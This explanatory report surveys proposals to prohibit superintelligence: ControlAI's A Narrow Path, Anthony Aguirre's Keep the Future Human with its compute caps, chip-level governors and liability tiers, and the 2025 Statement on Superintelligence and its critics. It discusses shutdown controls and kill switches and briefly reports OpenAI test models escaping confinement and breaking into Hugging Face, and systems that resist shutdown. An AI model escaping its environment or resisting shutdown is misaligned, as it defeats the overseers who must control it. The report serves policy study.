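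Developers would also need a way to specify what a system must never do and to show that it never will. Programmers already do this for some software, including programs for military helicopters, by mathematically proving that the code meets its specification. The method is slow and expensive. Miotti would accept a partial proof at first, such as a proof that a system with a fixed amount of computation and no internet access could not do serious damage.

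His interviewer doubted that theory has to come first, since engineers built and improved steam engines before anyone understood heat. Miotti answered, much as Yudkowsky had argued, that a failed superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it. His better example is the atomic bomb. Its designers worried that the first test might set fire to the atmosphere, but they could calculate the risk because they had a theory of nuclear physics. AI developers have no comparable theory.

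Meeting these conditions would allow transformative AI, which Miotti distinguishes from superintelligence and wants as a tool, but the ban on superintelligence would remain. He leaves open whether people should ever build anything beyond transformative AI. In practice, Phase 2 would raise the level at which the prohibition begins and might never remove it.

### Criticisms and replies

When ControlAI announced the plan on the discussion site LessWrong, the ban on AI that improves AI drew the most detailed objections. One reader thought it added little to the other safety conditions and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. The line between major and trivial help from AI is hard to draw. Programmers often have an AI assistant write a function and then edit it. They could have written every line themselves, but the assistant may save them hours. AI companies would also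 have a strong incentive to call their own uses trivial, since they compete on research speed.

The authors replied that the ban left most software alone because it applied only to found systems. Another reader then asked whether nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, was a found system. Under the paper's definition, they are, but the ban does not forbid found systems as such. A hospital or a bank could keep using ChatGPT, and the ban would mainly affect AI companies' own research. The definition therefore addresses the worry about ordinary users but does little to address the original objection, which concerned the companies.

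A reader who had written a rival plan argued that monitoring large data centres would not stop improvements in methods, which researchers can make on much less hardware. Miotti's answer is to combine limits on computation with the ban on self-improvement and the comparison with remote workers. This is better than a compute cap alone, but the comparison can only catch an existing system that a regulator gets to test, so a small group that kept its model secret would avoid it.

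Another commenter noted that a cloud company or developer might hesitate to shut down a model at a heavy cost to itself, and suggested letting the regulator do it instead, with companies allowed to sue over needless shutdowns. The commenter then concluded that the plan probably intended to give the regulator this power in the long run, through controls in the chips, and to rely on the companies only as a stopgap. In the meantime, the decision would still rest with the companies, which would lose most from a shutdown.

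One reader checked the sources in the introduction and judged only about half of its claims well supported. As evidence that AI can rival humanity, *A Narrow Path* cites a 2023 article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test. The reader thought the claim was probably true anyway and considered the introduction typical of advocacy. Another reader noted that the plan supports its claim that superintelligence is a matter of "when", not "if", with a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, full of phrases such as "I expect". These faults weaken the plan's account of the risk more than its policies, but its 20-year timeframe is based partly on forecasts like these.

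ControlAI also held a policy sprint with Apart Research, which organises short research competitions, in which participants looked for ways the plan could fail, according to Longterm Wiki. One participant considered how it would work in China and doubted that regulators there could act independently of the government, as *A Narrow Path* requires. Local officials might also protect a successful laboratory. During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A laboratory could also train several models just below the threshold, merge them, and pass an audit that looked only at paperwork.

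The same participant's largest worry was that China would have less reason to keep the agreement once it could make its own advanced chips, and that the plan leaves this danger to Phase 1. The plan has partial answers. The Commission would carry out its own inspections, so the system would not depend only on national regulators, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already works in China with bodies inside Party-led ministries. GUARD would also give China a reason to stay. Miotti admits that cooperation may fail, but he thinks the alternative is for one nuclear power to force another to stop. That is a good reason to seek an agreement, though it does not make an agreement more likely to hold.

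### ControlAI's campaign

After writing *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI set out to persuade lawmakers one at a time. According to its campaign plan, the group first writes policies against superintelligence and its precursors. It then informs everyone involved in making law, including legislators, civil servants and journalists, and asks them to take a public position. ControlAI hoped that countries would adopt the measures separately and then build enough pressure for a treaty.

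The campaign began with a trial in Britain. In less than three months, more than 20 members of Parliament, from both houses and several parties, publicly supported the campaign. ControlAI says this was more than one in three of the lawmakers it briefed. By the end of 2025, the number of supporters had reached 100.

The lawmakers in the trial had agreed that AI poses a risk of extinction and that the most powerful systems need binding regulation. Someone could accept both points without wanting a prohibition. In its statement for Germany, ControlAI goes further and calls for an international regime to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. The group has also drafted legislation for Britain and the United States, including the bill that reached the British Parliament in 2026.

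## Keep the Future Human (Anthony Aguirre, March 2025)

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants nobody to build a system that is strong in all three of autonomy, generality and intelligence until its developers can guarantee that it is safe. He takes the letters of AGI to stand for these three properties. ControlAI's plan, by contrast, outlaws dangerous abilities one at a time.

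Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, but he thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan because it would send all the most advanced work through one international body. His plan has four parts: a common way of counting computation, hard caps on computation, strict liability for developers of the dangerous combination, and safety rules that tighten as systems get stronger.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

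Aguirre counts a system as strong in autonomy if it can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without much supervision. A system that someone could easily adapt to do this also counts. A system is strong in generality if it has a wide range of uses, handles tasks its developers never trained it for, and can learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, which for a general system means a broad range of tasks.

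Self-driving cars and trading bots are autonomous, but each does one job. GPT-4 is general, but Aguirre rates it below expert level and does not consider it autonomous. AlphaFold outperforms experts, but only at one task.

Aguirre accepts systems that lack one of the three properties because the missing property gives people a way to stay in control. People know what kind of harm to expect from a narrow system. A passive system can only advise, so a person has to act before anything happens, and a weak system is unlikely to outwit its supervisors. A system that is highly general, autonomous and intelligent has none of these limits. Aguirre does not claim that the other systems are safe, but he compares them to a chainsaw and the system with all three properties to a pet tiger.

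Some of Aguirre's examples are hard to classify. He counts MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go and video games without knowing the rules in advance, as strong in generality. But it only plays games, and he uses AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, as an example of a narrow system. A regulator would have to decide how many games a system must play to count as performing a wide range of tasks.

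### Counting the computation

A cap on computation is only useful if everyone counts in the same way, so Aguirre wants a standards body, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the United States, to write a detailed method for counting it. Governments would then require developers to report every model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Developers could start by submitting good-faith estimates every quarter. Eventually, each model output would carry a cryptographic record of the computation behind it.

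His method counts every calculation that could have changed the output. For a single model trained on human writing, this is the figure developers already publish. But the total for a fine-tuned model also includes the computation used for the original, and the total for a small model trained on a larger one's answers includes the computation used for the larger one. If a company used 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a large model and 2 × 10²⁵ on training a small one to imitate it, the small one would count as 9.2 × 10²⁶.

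The count also covers every network that contributes to an answer. Five models that each took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train would count as 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP when working together. This addresses the merging loophole that one critic of *A Narrow Path* was worried about.

The method still has gaps. The count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the material passed from one model to the next, so a developer near the cap could have staff edit that material and argue that the count should start again. The count also excludes models that a developer trains and then rejects on human judgement, although the developer may learn a lot from them.

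### The two caps

Aguirre proposes initial caps of 10²⁷ FLOP on all the computation that goes into any output and 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running speed, each a hundred times the corresponding reporting threshold. The two caps are consistent with each other, since a cluster running at the speed cap would reach the total cap in just under four months, a plausible length for a large training run.

Aguirre estimates that his reporting threshold for speed corresponds to about a thousand Nvidia H100 chips, which were common in early 2025, or about a hundred of the newer B200s, costing around $5 million. The cap on speed would therefore correspond to roughly 100,000 H100s, or 10,000 B200s costing around $500 million. A top-end gaming graphics card, at 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, would need nearly 100,000 years to reach the training cap.

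Aguirre notes that 10²⁷ FLOP, about fifty times his estimate for GPT-4, was more than anyone had used to train a system by March 2025. Unlike Miotti's cap of 10²⁴, his cap would therefore not have forced any company to withdraw a product. Aguirre accepts that a larger or smaller number may prove better once researchers understand how capability grows with computation.

By Aguirre's figures, a single system at the speed cap could do the work of 10,000 to 100,000 GPT-4-class models running at human speed. He expects the caps to prevent runaway progress to superintelligence, but concedes that they would have to be quite low to prevent an AGI that could seriously disrupt society. He relies on liability and safety rules for that.

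### Enforcing the caps in law and in chips

In Aguirre's example of how this could happen, the US government would move first, asking every company that is based in the country, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop training runs above the cap. It would press other countries to do the same and warn that it might lift its own pause if they refused. Within about a year, developers would have to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and chip makers would have to build controls into their products.

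The United States, China and any other country that makes advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Large clusters would report their computation directly to it and need its permission to keep running. Members would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that stayed out. The caps would become legally binding only at the last stage, so for the first year or more they would depend on companies complying with a government request.

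The controls in the chips rest on cryptography. Each chip would hold a secret key that nobody can extract, which it would use to sign messages. A "governor", at first probably the company that sold the chip, could then do several things:

- **Locate a chip.** No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that returns a signed message within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the station that sent it.
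- **Limit the size of a cluster.** Each chip could connect only to chips on an approved list. Training large models requires very fast connections between chips, so this would limit how large a model the owner could train.
- **Meter the work.** A chip would stop after a set amount of computation unless the governor renewed its licence. Frequent renewals would double as an off switch.
- **Record the training.** The chips could produce proof of which code, data and amount of computation went into a model.

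Several governors could share control. If running a cluster required approval from three out of five, any three could shut it down by refusing. Aguirre thinks existing chips have the hardware for a first version, though a robust system would need new designs. He also stresses that governors would see how much computation a customer used but not its data or models.

### How strict liability would change a company's decision

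Under ordinary negligence law, someone harmed by a product usually has to show that its maker was careless. Aguirre thinks this works badly for AI, because nobody fully understands how the systems work and many firms may have contributed to a single system. Lawsuits take years and usually end in payments that are too small to matter much to large companies.

Aguirre proposes that legislators treat a system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent as "abnormally dangerous", a category that American law already applies to activities such as using explosives. Its developer would be liable for the harm it caused even if nobody could prove carelessness. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full damages from any of the companies responsible, which would then divide the cost among themselves. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross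 negligence or wilful misconduct, and the worst cases would be crimes.

Suppose a company expects to earn $2 billion by releasing an autonomous general agent, and there is a 1% chance that the agent will do $300 billion of damage. The expected damage is $3 billion, so society would lose more than the company would gain. If victims could prove negligence only one time in ten, the company's expected liability would be $300 million, and it would probably release the agent. Under strict liability, its expected liability would be $3 billion, and it would have to make the agent safer or drop it.

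This reasoning fails when the damage is more than the company could pay. A company worth $50 billion cannot lose more than that, so a 1% chance of ruin costs its shareholders only $500 million in expected losses, and the release looks profitable again. Personal and criminal liability would help, since a director can go to prison whatever the company is worth. Aguirre would also let judges halt dangerous training. He accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm, but wants it mainly because legislators could clarify it quickly, whereas the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to law.

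Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it has sufficient safety guarantees. They would submit a safety case, a documented argument with evidence, to a public agency or an auditor that the agency recognised. A system that used no more than a tenth of the computation allowed by the caps would qualify on that basis alone.

### The graded safety rules

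Aguirre expects regulation to replace liability as the main safeguard over time. He sorts systems into five tiers:

| Tier | System | Requirement before training | Requirement before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | None | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
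| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on the risk of major harm, a permanent kill switch, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
| 4 | Above either cap | Banned until an international agreement raises the cap | Same ban |

Only the top tier is strictly a prohibition. Aguirre describes his measures as a prohibition on full AGI too, but tier 3 is a licensing scheme whose requirements nobody can currently meet. A company that learned how to meet them could release an AGI without waiting for a treaty or a vote.

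The rules for tier 3 also leave a dangerous gap between training and release. In the table, a company needs an approved plan to start training but does not have to prove that the system is safe until it seeks to release it. Aguirre warns elsewhere against building systems before deciding whether they are unsafe, because their owners will be under pressure to use them and others may steal them. The main text of his essay fits this warning better, since it requires guarantees before development at the top of the licensing scale.

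### A drug-discovery tool and an autonomous agent

A program that proposes molecules to block a particular protein might outperform any chemist at that task. It would still be narrow, and it would be passive as long as chemists decided which molecules to make. Aguirre's scheme would put it in tier 1, so its developer could train it without telling anyone and would face only ordinary liability once the developer had shown that the program was narrow or passive. The computation required would be no obstacle either, since AlphaFold used about one hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4.

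If the developer connected the program to a robotic laboratory that made and tested the molecules by itself, the program would become autonomous as well as intelligent and move to tier 2. Some narrow programs deserve more scrutiny than they would get based on the three properties alone. For example, Aguirre would put an AI with expert knowledge of virology in a higher tier even if it were passive.

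Suppose another company wants to build an agent that can run a whole research department. Staff would give it a goal, and over several weeks it would choose projects, write software, hire contractors and spend money. If it did all this as well as experts, it would belong in tier 3. A training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be legal under the cap but too large for the automatic exemption from strict liability.

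The company could make the agent passive, so that it drafted plans for the staff to carry out, or restrict it to one task, such as checking invoices. Either change would put the agent in a lower tier and could qualify the company for a safe harbour from strict liability. Aguirre hopes that most companies would make changes like these and that research money would shift in the same direction.

### Tool AI and the condition for going further

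Aguirre expects Tool AI to support an enormous industry. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter on what to build instead, he counts general systems at a human level, very capable systems that only answer questions, and specialised systems that outperform people as Tool AI. Developers could also combine several components into a more powerful system, provided people could understand how the parts worked together.

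Aguirre wants people to make the important decisions, as they do with most current systems. For any system that acts alone, he would require a guarantee, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a good reason to believe it. Like Miotti, he hopes for mathematical proofs, for example that a person can always shut a system down, though these would be far harder to produce for a large neural network than for a short program.

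Aguirre argues that Tool AI could deliver almost everything people want from AGI, since millions of existing scientists could work faster with better tools. He admits that some medical advances would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". On the campaign site for Keep the Future Human, the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorses the argument that people can have the enormous benefits they expect from AGI without building it.

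Tool AI would still cause serious problems. It could help people make chemical weapons and flood the internet with impersonations, and Aguirre expects it to displace many workers. He cites economic modelling by Anton Korinek and collaborators in which wages rise as machines take over parts of people's jobs, then collapse once they take over too much. He sees this as a reason to stop before AGI. He asks in the essay whether people can manage these problems, and answers "a clear...maybe".

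The international agency could raise the caps to allow more powerful systems if it judged this safe and advisable, which Aguirre suggests would require something like provable safety guarantees. He also wants a meaningful global discussion first. The Statement on Superintelligence, which his institute issued seven months later, similarly calls for both scientific consensus on safety and public support before its proposed prohibition is lifted. Aguirre allows that people might one day decide to let machines run the world, if they were convinced that the machines would do it better and treat them well.

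### From "Close the Gates" to "Keep the Future Human"

Aguirre first published the essay in November 2023 under a title beginning "Close the Gates". He revised it in early 2024 and again that September, and renamed it "Keep the Future Human" in March 2025. The "gates" are the points past which he thinks development should not go.

The earlier versions targeted "superhuman general-purpose AI", defined by how well a system performs across intellectual tasks. The definition left out autonomy, so it could have covered an expert system that only answered questions. The 2025 version made autonomy one of the three tests and allowed such a system under tier 2.

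Aguirre's proposed limits on computation became much looser. In the text written before the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, he argued for stopping at about the level AI had already reached. He left the exact limits open but gave 10²⁵ FLOP for training and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for running as examples. In September 2024, he used 10²⁵ FLOP as the level above which developers would have to register a training run. The March 2025 caps are a hundred times higher than his first examples for training and ten thousand times higher for running speed.

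Aguirre originally argued for stopping at the current level because nobody knows which generation of AI people will no longer be able to control. That reason applied equally in March 2025, when a cap of 10²⁷ left room for larger systems than anyone had trained. The new version partly compensates with liability and graded rules that would restrict systems below the cap, whereas the early text relied mainly on the limits themselves.

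Aguirre also changed the terms of the American pause. In the earlier essay it was indefinite, while in the 2025 version the government would warn other countries that it might end the pause if they did not follow. The closing of the 2025 version is also less final, as it drops the phrase "Not now, perhaps not ever", which ended the earlier essay's call against superhuman AI.

### Objections and Aguirre's replies

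Someone could turn a passive tool into an agent after its release by writing software that feeds the model its own answers and lets it act on them. Programmers had already built such software around GPT-4 when Aguirre was writing early versions of the paper. He therefore counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so, and a developer who claims that a system is passive must show that it would remain so after modest changes. For models with published weights, he would have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguard they can.

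This reply preserves the rule but leaves less room for Tool AI. If a little extra software can make a capable general model autonomous, the model is already in tier 3, even if its developer sells it only as a source of answers. Aguirre admits that improving one property tends to improve the others and that a very capable general system may be hard to keep passive. He suggests training models to have a limited ability to plan or to avoid questions about what to do. It is an open question whether either approach would still work after a determined user modified the model.

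People could also connect many permitted systems into something superhuman. The caps count the total computation of connected networks, so they would catch the largest combinations, but better methods might make smaller ones powerful enough. In the early text, Aguirre argues that a network of understandable parts would at least be easier to manage than one giant model. He acknowledges that this holds only if its builders design it to be understandable.

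Others may object to the power his controls would give the government over computing. Aguirre concedes that, within a country, they would look a lot like nationalising computation. But he thinks this is much safer than governments merging with the companies that own the most powerful models, and he notes that the controls would cover only large clusters.

Progress in hardware and methods is a harder problem for the caps. As chips get cheaper, more buyers could afford a cluster near the cap. Methods may improve even faster. Research that Aguirre cites found that the computation needed for a given result in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general-purpose AI improved at that rate, a model trained at the cap after five years would be as capable as one that needed about 10²⁹ FLOP at the start. To keep capability constant over those five years, the agency would have to lower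 the cap from 10²⁷ to about 10²⁵ FLOP, which is Aguirre's threshold for reporting. He accepts that the caps will become harder to maintain and may stop being useful, but he defends them as a way to gain time.

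## The Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025)

On 22 October 2025, Aguirre's Future of Life Institute released the 30-word Statement on Superintelligence and invited people to sign it. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that ..." and "strong public buy-in".

The Future of Life Institute put a short preamble above the one-sentence statement. The preamble explains the worry about superintelligence and contains the only definition of superintelligence. It gives the statement's purpose as creating common knowledge that a growing number of experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence".

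### What the sentence settles

The statement defines superintelligence in passing, when it says that many leading AI companies want to build superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Under this definition, a model that outdid every living mathematician, programmer and lawyer but ran a company worse than an ordinary manager would not count as superintelligence. The same model might qualify under the less demanding definition in the institute's launch press release, which its website now carries as Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The release describes superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". Neither version makes clear whether "all humans" means each person separately or everyone working together. ControlAI's campaign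 plan uses the second meaning.

The signatories call for a prohibition but do not name who should impose it. The institute's 2023 letter, by contrast, was addressed to the laboratories and, if they failed to act, to governments. The 2025 statement can therefore be signed by supporters of a world treaty or an act of Congress, and by people who would accept a ban in one country. It includes no penalties, inspections or limits on computation, though the word "prohibition" suggests that a voluntary promise from the companies would not be enough.

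"Development" covers work before release, so a company could not build a superintelligence and keep it for its own use. But it is hard to say when that work begins, since any new general-purpose model could be a step towards superintelligence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, offered an interpretation in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, written as thezvi. He thinks nobody should be allowed to do anything that has a substantial chance of directly creating a superintelligence, but companies could continue to train ordinary models. He added that the Statement's loudest opponents did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable ban would barely affect AI development during that time. Somebody would still have to estimate the chance of creating a superintelligence before each large training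 run, and no reliable method exists for doing so.

The first condition requires scientists to agree that the development "will be done" safely, which is a forecast about a system that does not exist yet. "Broad" presumably means less than unanimous, but the statement does not specify which scientists count, and many of the leading experts work for companies that want to build superintelligence. A government could also meet this condition with an obedient superintelligence that it used to oppress people.

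Only the second condition could stop such a project, and it does not specify which public has to agree. Most Americans might accept something that most Indians opposed. The wording "not lifted before" also makes the two conditions a minimum, so a government could keep the ban even after both are met.

### Who signed and who did not

More than 800 people had signed the statement at its launch, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). They included Stuart Russell, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Hardin counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories.

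The politics of the list were more unusual. Conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed alongside Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Bush and Obama; evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim; Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI; and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, the organisers tried to appeal to President Trump's movement by including Bannon and Beck, while Trump's staff were trying to reduce limits on AI.

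Most of the signatures came within days. The institute claimed more than 15,000 on launch day, thezvi counted 32,214 soon afterwards, and the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reported almost 65,000 by about the end of October. The total was 71,390 in late July 2026, more than twice that of the 2023 letter. It includes 5,000 people who signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō. Without them, growth after the first two weeks may have been very small.

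Hardly anyone at the leading AI companies signed. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) listed six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, none of them in the corporate leadership. It listed nobody at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The only company leader it listed was Peng Zhang, the chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai. The institute had earlier claimed in its newsletter that Meta researchers signed, which is consistent with the November list only if they no longer worked there.

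Company leaders were more willing to sign "Pacing the Frontier", a milder text published in July 2026. Its signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development, but did not ask it to forbid anything.

More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed, though Sam Altman did not, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. The week before, OpenAI revealed that models it was testing had escaped their confined environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. The difference between 15 signatures and more than 1,000 therefore reflects both a smaller request and a more alarming year.

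### What the signatories thought they were asking for

Comments in the press release show that signatories had quite different policies in mind. The actor Stephen Fry thought a superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, no scientific consensus could satisfy the first condition, and the ban would be permanent. Moore called superintelligence immoral and "completely unnecessary", which also suggests a permanent ban. Bengio, by contrast, wrote about how "to safely advance toward superintelligence". He wanted scientists first to work out how to design systems incapable of harming people, and the public to have much more say.

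Russell said the Statement was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say could cause human extinction. This is a fair summary of the first condition, but it omits the second, public support for building superintelligence, which a company could fail to win even with excellent safety measures.

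Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, wrote about AGI instead of superintelligence, saying it must not be "unleashed" until its developers and funders know that it cannot escape human control. This could be a rule about release, with the companies judging whether the condition is met. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt mostly objected to AI that imitates people, grooms children and sells advertising, none of which requires superintelligence.

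Even the campaign's publicity was inconsistent about what should be banned. In the press release, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that experts want to ban superintelligence. The campaign's sharing page, *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, gives supporters posts that call for a ban on its "reckless development", a ban that could still allow careful development.

Tegmark later described the signatories' motives. Mullen saw loss of control as a threat to national security, whether a person or a machine overthrew the government. Bannon feared that machines would make workers economically obsolete and dependent on handouts, and Tegmark said Senator Bernie Sanders shared this worry. Some faith leaders thought that superintelligence would damage human dignity or that building it would amount to building a rival god. A superintelligence that everyone could control would satisfy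 Mullen but not necessarily the others, so the signatories might disagree about when to lift the ban.

### Dean Ball's objections

The best-known critic of the wording was Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In an exchange on X reported by thezvi, he said any version concrete enough to put into practice "would not feel nice to sign". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, agreed and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter, although it would still allow companies to build any AI short of superintelligence.

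Ball set out his reasons in November 2025 in a debate with Tegmark, which Liron Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. His first point was that a ban requires a law that defines superintelligence. He described a system that solves all the famous open problems in mathematics, speeds up many sciences including AI research, and reasons about law and writes code better than any human. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would pose the risks that worried Tegmark, but he said almost any legal definition of superintelligence could ban it. He thought that in practice legislators would look at the next models and pick one that sounded too frightening, perhaps GPT-7.

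His second point is that scientists cannot find out whether a superintelligence is safe by speculating, so somebody has to build at least large parts of one and test it in a confined setting. If the law forbids that, the scientific consensus required by the first condition for lifting the ban can never form. If the law exempts an approved group, that group has a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. Ball feared the resulting tyranny more than he feared losing a race to China. He had said on X that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever", because he could not see the "until proven safe" part working.

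The monopoly Ball feared is close to what Miotti and his colleagues had proposed, first as an international consortium and then as GUARD. Anyone who wants to avoid such a monopoly has to show that safety research can get far enough without building the forbidden system. A critic of Ball on X, whom Mowshowitz identifies as Simeon, argued that developers can prove safety before they build, and that societies already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and thought the realistic aim was to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The statement calls for consensus rather than proof, but Ball's question about where the evidence would come from still applies.

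### Tegmark's "FDA for AI"

Tegmark replied in the debate that a law need not define superintelligence. He wanted a regulator that would approve AI systems as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. The FDA does not need a list of banned birth defects, because companies have to measure a drug's side effects and independent experts weigh them against the benefits. Similarly, if credible experts considered an AI system dangerous, the company would have to show that the system would not escape control or help terrorists make biological weapons. The regulator would reject the system until the company could show this.

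Ball pointed out that this was a licensing regime and no longer a ban. Tegmark accepted the comparison with other industries. He said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, that before launching a system, a company make a good quantitative case that it will not overthrow the American government. That is much weaker than the Statement, since it applies at launch and does not require public support. The escape at OpenAI happened during testing, so a check before launch would not have prevented it. Tegmark's other example, nuclear power, fits the Statement better because, he said, a company must calculate that a reactor's risk of meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start construction.

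Ball thought that a regulator could check such claims for aircraft because it can ask about particular parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, but that nobody knows the equivalent questions for a general-purpose model. He also expected that people whose jobs or businesses AI threatened would use a broad regulator to block useful systems. Even if Tegmark's single requirement started out narrow, Ball doubted that democratic politics would keep it that way.

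Much of their disagreement comes from their different estimates of the danger. Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if there is no regulation. At the end, Ball remarked that Tegmark had not spent much time defending the Statement itself. This was fair, because Tegmark had defended a regulator, which a person could support without signing the Statement.

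### Conditions that no technology has met

A reader of Mowshowitz's post made a simpler objection, asking whether any technology had ever met the two conditions. The printing press, cars, television and mobile phones all caused moral panics, so the reader suspected that the conditions were an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever.

These examples mostly concern public support, and they show less than they seem to. Millions of people bought cars while others complained about them, so a moral panic can coexist with strong support. Nobody asked for scientific consensus before people built the first cars, so history cannot show that reaching one would have been impossible. The recombinant DNA pause of the 1970s is a better test, but those scientists only had to agree on how to run laboratory experiments, which is much easier than agreeing on how to control something more intelligent than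 themselves.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, gave a reason to take the second condition, public buy-in, seriously. He remembered hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI", because otherwise people would be angry and not let it build one. If the companies themselves worry about public permission, asking for it is not unrealistic. However, they may be able to win it through advertising more easily than the signatories would like.

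### The defence of a vague sentence

Tegmark told Ball that the vagueness was "not a bug, but a feature". He argued that campaigners against child labour could call it wrong without defining "child" or "labour", and that legislators worked out the ages and hours once enough people agreed. Ball answered that child labour is far easier to regulate. The difference is real because moving the legal age from 14 to 15 changes a law only a little, while the choice between two reasonable definitions of superintelligence could determine whether a model that a company plans to sell next year is banned.

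The blogger Scott Alexander also defended statements that express values without proposing a method, arguing that they create common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. Many people may privately oppose superintelligence but stay quiet because they think they are alone. They can see from a public list of signatories that others agree, and politicians can then ask experts to draft the details.

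The Center for AI Safety, which organised the one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023, similarly argued in its newsletter that such a broad list of signatories makes worries about superintelligence harder to dismiss. Critics used to dismiss them because scientists and the public did not seem to share them. The Center also cited the institute's poll, in which about two in three American adults agreed with the signatories. Mowshowitz placed the Statement between the two texts of 2023, because it asks for more than making the risk a priority but does not demand an immediate halt. He had come to regret welcoming the pause letter, which opponents had used for years to mock anyone who raised the risks of advanced AI.

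The list of signatories is good evidence that people who agree on little else oppose a race to superintelligence, but weaker evidence that they support a prohibition, since Russell did not think he was signing one. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed although he would have written a different statement, and others probably did the same. Common knowledge of this opposition can lead to the drafting of a law, but the drafters cannot assume that the signatories will like the result.

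### What followed

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took up the statement's call for a prohibition by publishing a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, presents it as a description of "what such a prohibition could look like in practice". In March 2026 a new coalition, whose signatories again included Bengio, Branson and Rice, reused both of the statement's conditions in the Pro-Human AI Declaration. According to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the coalition also wanted mandatory off-switches and a ban on systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown.

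That month Sanders quoted the Statement's sentence almost in full in a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). He credited it to Hinton, Bengio and other technology leaders and used it as evidence that experts had called for "regulation and reasonable pauses". The bill would stop the construction of large AI data centres until Congress passed laws on product safety, workers' share of the gains, electricity prices and the environment. It does not require scientific consensus on superintelligence before construction resumes, so a reader who knew the Statement only from this bill would take it for a call to slow down.

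In September, Sanders and Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, though Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, had signed the Statement the year before. Some AI company employees again went further than their leaders. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who publicly supported the bill.

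The September bill drops both of the Statement's conditions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, describes the ban as permanent. The office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* also sets a lower threshold than the preamble, covering AI that only matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. Anyone who signed the Statement because it left a way to build superintelligence safely, as Bengio's comment suggests he did, would have to give up that possibility to support the bill.

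## The draft treaty of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (November 2025)

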